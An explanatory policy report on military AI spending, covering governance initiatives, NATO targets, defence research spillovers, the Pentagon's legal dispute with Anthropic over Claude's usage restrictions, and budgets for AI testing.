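South Korea hosted the 2024 military summit and signed the A Coruña declaration. Its government then raised funding for military AI and unmanned systems by 45% for 2027. This doesn't conflict with the declaration, which sets no limit on spending. Following the declaration might raise military AI spending slightly, because testing and human supervision cost money.

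In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can give orders to a state.

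The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it, but it does not cover national defence. Civilian and military AI therefore come under separate rules, much as they come under separate strategies in Britain and India.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The organization's stated aims include sharing AI technology with developing countries and coordinating rules. Members might receive civilian aid through it in the form of Chinese models or computing. It could also draw some of them towards Chinese suppliers, as American export packages would draw others towards American ones.

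On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It is only a proposal and does not yet bind anyone. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which gives it a wider reach than NATO but will make it difficult to agree on strict wording about military AI.

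### Whether members would have spent the money anyway

Sceptics can fairly argue that governments agree to do what they already planned to do, and NATO's spending figures partly support them. CSIS calculates that defence spending by the European allies and Canada rose by 33% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54% between 2022 and 2025. That is about 3.6% a year in the first period and 15.5% in the second. The 2% target applied throughout, so it can't explain the faster growth. The obvious cause is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

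Spending growth has not sped up since the 2025 pledge either. The same countries' spending rose by nearly 20% in 2025, a year for which most governments had set their budgets before the summit in The Hague. NATO estimates that it will rise by about 11% in 2026, to $634 billion at 2021 prices. The countries that spend most as a share of GDP are Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, which all border Russian territory and so had a strong reason to spend even without a target.

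But other evidence suggests that targets do matter. ICDS finds that 12 allies spent only just over 2% of GDP on defence in 2025, and that ten will be only slightly above that level in 2026. These countries differ greatly in wealth and in distance from Russia, so without a target, so many probably wouldn't have settled near the same figure. Equipment's average share of military budgets also rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025, well past NATO's target of 20%. The war may explain much of that rise too, since allies have had to replace the weapons they sent to Ukraine.

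Spain is the clearest case of outside pressure making a difference. It accepted the 2% target in 2014 but was still at 1.4% ten years later. *The defence dilemma* (2025), from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, describes a 2018 letter from President Trump asking Spain to reach 2%, and a further American request in 2025, shortly before Sánchez announced the extra money. The target alone had achieved little, but it seems to have worked when the United States pressed hard and other allies were already raising their budgets.

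On AI, the evidence supports the sceptics. France announced its €300 million a year for defence AI in March 2024, fifteen months before the pledge. Britain's four AI programmes came after the pledge, but they follow a defence review that the government published earlier in the month of the summit. South Korea, which is outside NATO, is raising its military AI funding quickly without an alliance target. The 5% pledge may make such programmes easier to afford, but there is no sign that it started them.

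NATO's newest target, agreed in Ankara as part of an initiative called Drone Edge, is to invest more than $40 billion over five years in counter-drone systems (NATO, 2026). Many of these systems depend on AI to detect and identify drones, so this is close to an alliance target for AI under the broad definition. But the Pentagon has requested $20.6 billion for counter-drone work in fiscal 2027 alone. Of that, $14.4 billion depends on reconciliation. The remaining $6.2 billion, if repeated each year, would come to $31 billion over five years. If American spending counts towards the target, the United States could meet three-quarters of it by keeping its spending at that level, and the other 31 allies would have to find less than $2 billion a year between them.

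## What defence money does to civilian AI

When governments spend more on defence research, private companies tend to spend more on their own research, which suggests that military AI could benefit civilians too. But this evidence concerns research funding, so it may not apply to much of the AI that armed forces now buy, which is finished software from companies that already spend far more on AI than governments do. The gain could also disappear if a government pays for military AI by cutting other research.

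### Two opposed claims

The case that defence spending feeds civilian AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Armed forces pay for work that is too early or too risky for private investors.
2. Much of the resulting knowledge is dual-use, so companies can put it into civilian products.
3. Companies that receive defence money add money of their own.
4. Civilian AI therefore ends up with more knowledge and more investment.

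The case that it drains civilian AI starts from scarcity:

1. In any given year there is only so much public money, and only so many AI researchers and advanced chips.
2. More military spending leaves less of each for everyone else.
3. Secrecy and special military requirements keep much of the resulting work from civilians.
4. Civilian AI therefore ends up with less than if civilians had used the same resources.

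The two arguments contradict each other only on how much military work reaches civilians. The first is mainly about private companies and the second about universities, hospitals and government offices, so private AI investment in a country could rise while its public services fall behind.

The optimists have good historical examples. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, funded the network that grew into the internet and much of the early university work on AI. But those were research grants, often for work that the researchers could publish.

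### What happened when defence research grew

The most relevant evidence comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, a 2019 working paper that the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published in 2025. The paper compares private research spending with the government research money that the same industry or firm had received earlier, using one data set on industries across OECD countries and another on individual firms in France.

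A simple comparison would be misleading because governments often fund industries that are already growing, where private research might have risen anyway. The economists therefore looked at changes in government funding that they could predict from defence research. Defence budgets rise and fall mostly because of wars and threats, so a jump in military research money for aircraft makers, for example, probably has little to do with how promising aircraft research looks that year. Economists call a predictor used this way an instrumental variable. The think tank ITIF (2019) notes that the study used the sharp increases in defence research after 2001.

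On average, a 10% increase in government research funding raised private research funding in the same industry or firm by 5% to 6%. For defence research funding in particular, ITIF puts the increase at 4.3%. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, and the additional private research raised productivity.

What a percentage like this means in dollars depends on how much each side was spending to begin with:

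extra private dollars per public dollar = percentage response × (private research ÷ public research)

ITIF calculates that the $70 billion the American government spent on defence research in 2004 led companies to spend about as much again on research. If private research rises by 0.43% for each 1% rise in public defence research, that implies private research was about 2.4 times as large as public defence research (0.43 × 2.4 ≈ 1).

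A war that raises research budgets also increases orders for finished weapons, and companies may do more research to win those orders. Some of the effect that the economists attribute to research money could therefore come from procurement.

Government research spending can also raise researchers' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, the economist Austan Goolsbee (1998) found that federal research spending in the United States raised the wages of scientists and engineers, particularly in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research money goes on salaries, and training more scientists takes years, so part of any increase pays the same people more for the same work. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring the wage increase could make research funding look 30% to 50% more effective than it is. Companies with no government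 money also have to pay the higher wages, so they get less research for the same budget, which is crowding out in the strict sense.

The two findings are compatible. Moretti and colleagues measured company spending, some of which may have gone on higher wages. But higher wages alone would not have raised productivity, so the spending must also have produced some additional useful research.

For the defence share, the study's most important limitation is that it estimates the effect of increasing government research money, not of moving it from one kind of research to another. If £1 million of research money moves from a civilian science budget to a military one, private research should rise in the industry that gains and fall in the industry that loses. If both respond equally, total private research in the country doesn't change. This applies directly to Britain, which is paying for part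 of its defence plan out of other departments' capital budgets, including science.

### Why AI may be different

The study's percentages give absurd results for AI. American agencies obligated $5.9 billion for AI in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, while companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars. If companies invested $300 billion, private spending would be about 51 times government spending, and a response of 0.43 would mean that each government dollar brought in $22 of private money. Much of the $300 billion pays for buildings and chips rather than research, but if only $60 billion were research, the formula would still give more than $4 per government dollar. Companies that spend on this scale are chasing commercial customers, and few would change their plans much because of a government grant.

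Research contracts pay companies to learn something new, whereas purchases such as licences for an existing chatbot pay them for something they have already built. Sales revenue can still help a small supplier survive or persuade investors that it has a market. That effect is probably largest for specialist firms such as Anduril, whose drones have limited civilian use, and smallest for the makers of general-purpose models, which have the most to offer civilians but need military revenue the least.

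The same imbalance weakens the crowding-out argument. If Congress approved the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI computing and the Pentagon spread it over four years, it would buy $11.5 billion of equipment a year. That would make chips slightly scarcer, but universities that cannot get enough of them are losing out mainly to technology companies. The same is true of researchers, whose salaries now depend much more on what the leading AI companies will pay than on defence budgets.

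The crowding-out argument is strongest for public money. A finance ministry with a fixed spending total has to choose between departments, and Britain has published the cuts it chose. For private research, no published study separates the effect of military AI spending from that of the commercial boom, and doing so would be difficult while both are growing so quickly.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

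A military customer can have great power over an AI company even if it spends little. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon wanted to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. The Pentagon held that the law already sets the limits and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. These facts, and most of those that follow, come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on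 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created with sabotage in mind, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March.

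Civilian agencies responded immediately. The Treasury, the State Department and the housing finance regulator cancelled or ended their use of Claude, the health department said it would disable it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

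Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Lin noted that the government had not rebutted this estimate. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but Lin answered that a preliminary injunction on 26 March had suspended the measures after four weeks, so the company never experienced them in full.

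The Pentagon's power here came from its influence over other people's contracts, which a count of AI spending cannot capture.

### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeals brief, and each went to a different court.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
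| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Their first disagreement comes mostly from the wording of the laws. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On that reading, a supplier with good intentions can still be a risk. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition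 in Section 3252.

Their second disagreement was about what Anthropic can do to a model that the Pentagon is already using. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a deployed model, and Lin found that the government no longer seriously claimed otherwise. The appeals court reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions, because it cannot use models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic decides how to train each one. Katsas also cited the danger that an overly restricted model could stop working during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is a reasonable concern about any AI supplier, though the Pentagon can test a new version before using it.

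The courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Lin found that officials wanted to punish the company for criticising them in public. She had some strong evidence. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security only days before calling it a threat, and the day after the formal determination a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But the Pentagon had objected to the restrictions in private for months, so it had a reason unrelated to speech for dropping the company. That reason is enough to explain ending the contract, but not banning companies from using Claude for non-military work.

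Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law covers deception and subversion, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being designated a threat.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. An early Lawfare analysis also acknowledged real concerns about Claude's reliability as a military product, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allows.

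On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

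The effect on civilian AI depends largely on how other companies respond. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might make them a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court and is not neutral, but the uncertainty is real. Companies may avoid restrictions that could offend a military customer, or avoid military work. They may also write separate terms for military users, as Anthropic had already done, which would leave their civilian products largely unchanged.

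### Budgets for testing AI

Both Britain and the United States spend much less on their civilian AI testing bodies than on military AI, but the gap is far wider in the United States.

| | Testing body | Military AI, same period | Military AI ÷ testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10m | $1.8bn requested | 180 |
| Britain, 2026/27 | £60m | £380m for "AI and autonomy" | 6 |
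| Britain, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £360m | £3.6bn for "AI and autonomy" | 10 |
| Britain, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £360m | £300m for four named AI programmes | 0.8 |

Congress set aside the American $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in its first year, before the government renamed it. The British £360 million is the AI Security Institute's original £240 million plus the £120 million from the Autumn Budget, assuming the government spends all of it by March 2030.

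On the narrow definition, Britain plans to spend slightly more on testing AI than on new military AI programmes. Its institute had about eight times as much money in 2026/27 as its American counterpart in 2024.

A large ratio does not prove that a government neglects safety. Testing a model costs much less than building one or installing it in a warship, and companies do much of the testing themselves. The American figure also leaves out other government testing. The 2025 reconciliation law provided $124 million for AI at the Pentagon's test centres, more than twelve times the civilian institute's 2024 budget. The National Security Agency's spending on testing AI models is secret.

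The comparison is more worrying for what it suggests about who will do the testing. Military test centres check whether a system works for the armed forces. They have little reason to examine whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or helps a fraudster, and they might not publish such problems if they found them. Civilian testers need to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company, and $10 million does not pay for many of them.

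### The case for a large defence share

The most common argument for military AI is deterrence. A government considering an attack weighs its chances of winning quickly, and those chances fall if its opponent can find and hit targets faster. If AI provides that speed, it may prevent a war that would cost far more than the software.

Deterrence depends on a country's military capability, not on the defence share of its AI spending. South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, is spending much more on military AI even though its defence share is falling. A government worried about deterrence can therefore build up its military AI while lowering the defence share.

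Rivals' spending makes the argument more urgent, because a country that waits to be certain about a secretive rival such as China may find out too late that it has fallen behind.

The known figures do not show the United States falling behind China in military AI spending. The Pentagon's narrow request for 2027 is about five times what CSET estimated that China's armed forces spent on AI in 2020. The Chinese figure is old and could be much too low, but an unreliable estimate of a rival's budget is a poor basis for setting one's own. China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces also suggests that a strong civilian AI sector is a military advantage.

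The war in Ukraine provides the most concrete evidence that AI has moved from laboratories into ordinary weapons. Cheap drones have destroyed equipment worth many times their price, and both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. One answer to jamming is software that can steer a drone over the last stretch without a pilot. Armies that did not prepare for these changes would probably suffer heavy losses in the first months of a similar war.

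Ukraine's experience supports only some kinds of military AI spending, however. Ukrainian drones use many civilian parts, and their makers change designs within weeks, often with small teams and little money. This is a good argument for flexible contracts and a large civilian electronics industry, but a much weaker one for a $46 billion network of military data centres or for ten-year software agreements that make it harder to change supplier.

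### The case against

Critics worry first about weak civilian capacity. Tax offices, hospitals and regulators also need AI, and staff who understand it well enough to buy it sensibly and supervise companies. If nearly all large contracts are military, as they are in the United States, suppliers have more reason to design for soldiers than for hospitals.

More money would not necessarily fix this, because a department without trained staff or clear rules would probably waste a larger budget, at least at first. A smaller defence budget would not automatically produce a larger civilian one either, because the legislature could use the savings to cut taxes or borrowing. The objection is stronger in Britain because of how the government paid for its defence plan.

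When a government moves AI work from civilian to military budgets, it also moves that work out of public view, and the secrecy makes it harder to notice when the AI fails or wastes money.

Defence ministries are right that publishing how a targeting system works would help an enemy fool it. Legislators and auditors with security clearance can examine some of what the public cannot. But neither fact justifies hiding total costs. Governments publish the price of submarines without revealing how quiet they are, and South Korea publishes a yearly figure for military AI.

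The last objection is that large military budgets feed an arms race. Each government sees its rival's spending as a threat and spends more in response, but neither becomes safer. Racing also encourages governments to deploy systems before testing them properly. Critics see that trade-off in Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which puts speed first.

The strongest counterargument is that one side's restraint does not lead the other to hold back. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily check what software a drone is running or how much a rival spends on it, so a government that cut its own budget would have to trust its rival to do the same. Agreed limits on AI budgets are therefore unrealistic for now. Limits on particular uses do not require either side to know the other's budget, and they have had slightly more success. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed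 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
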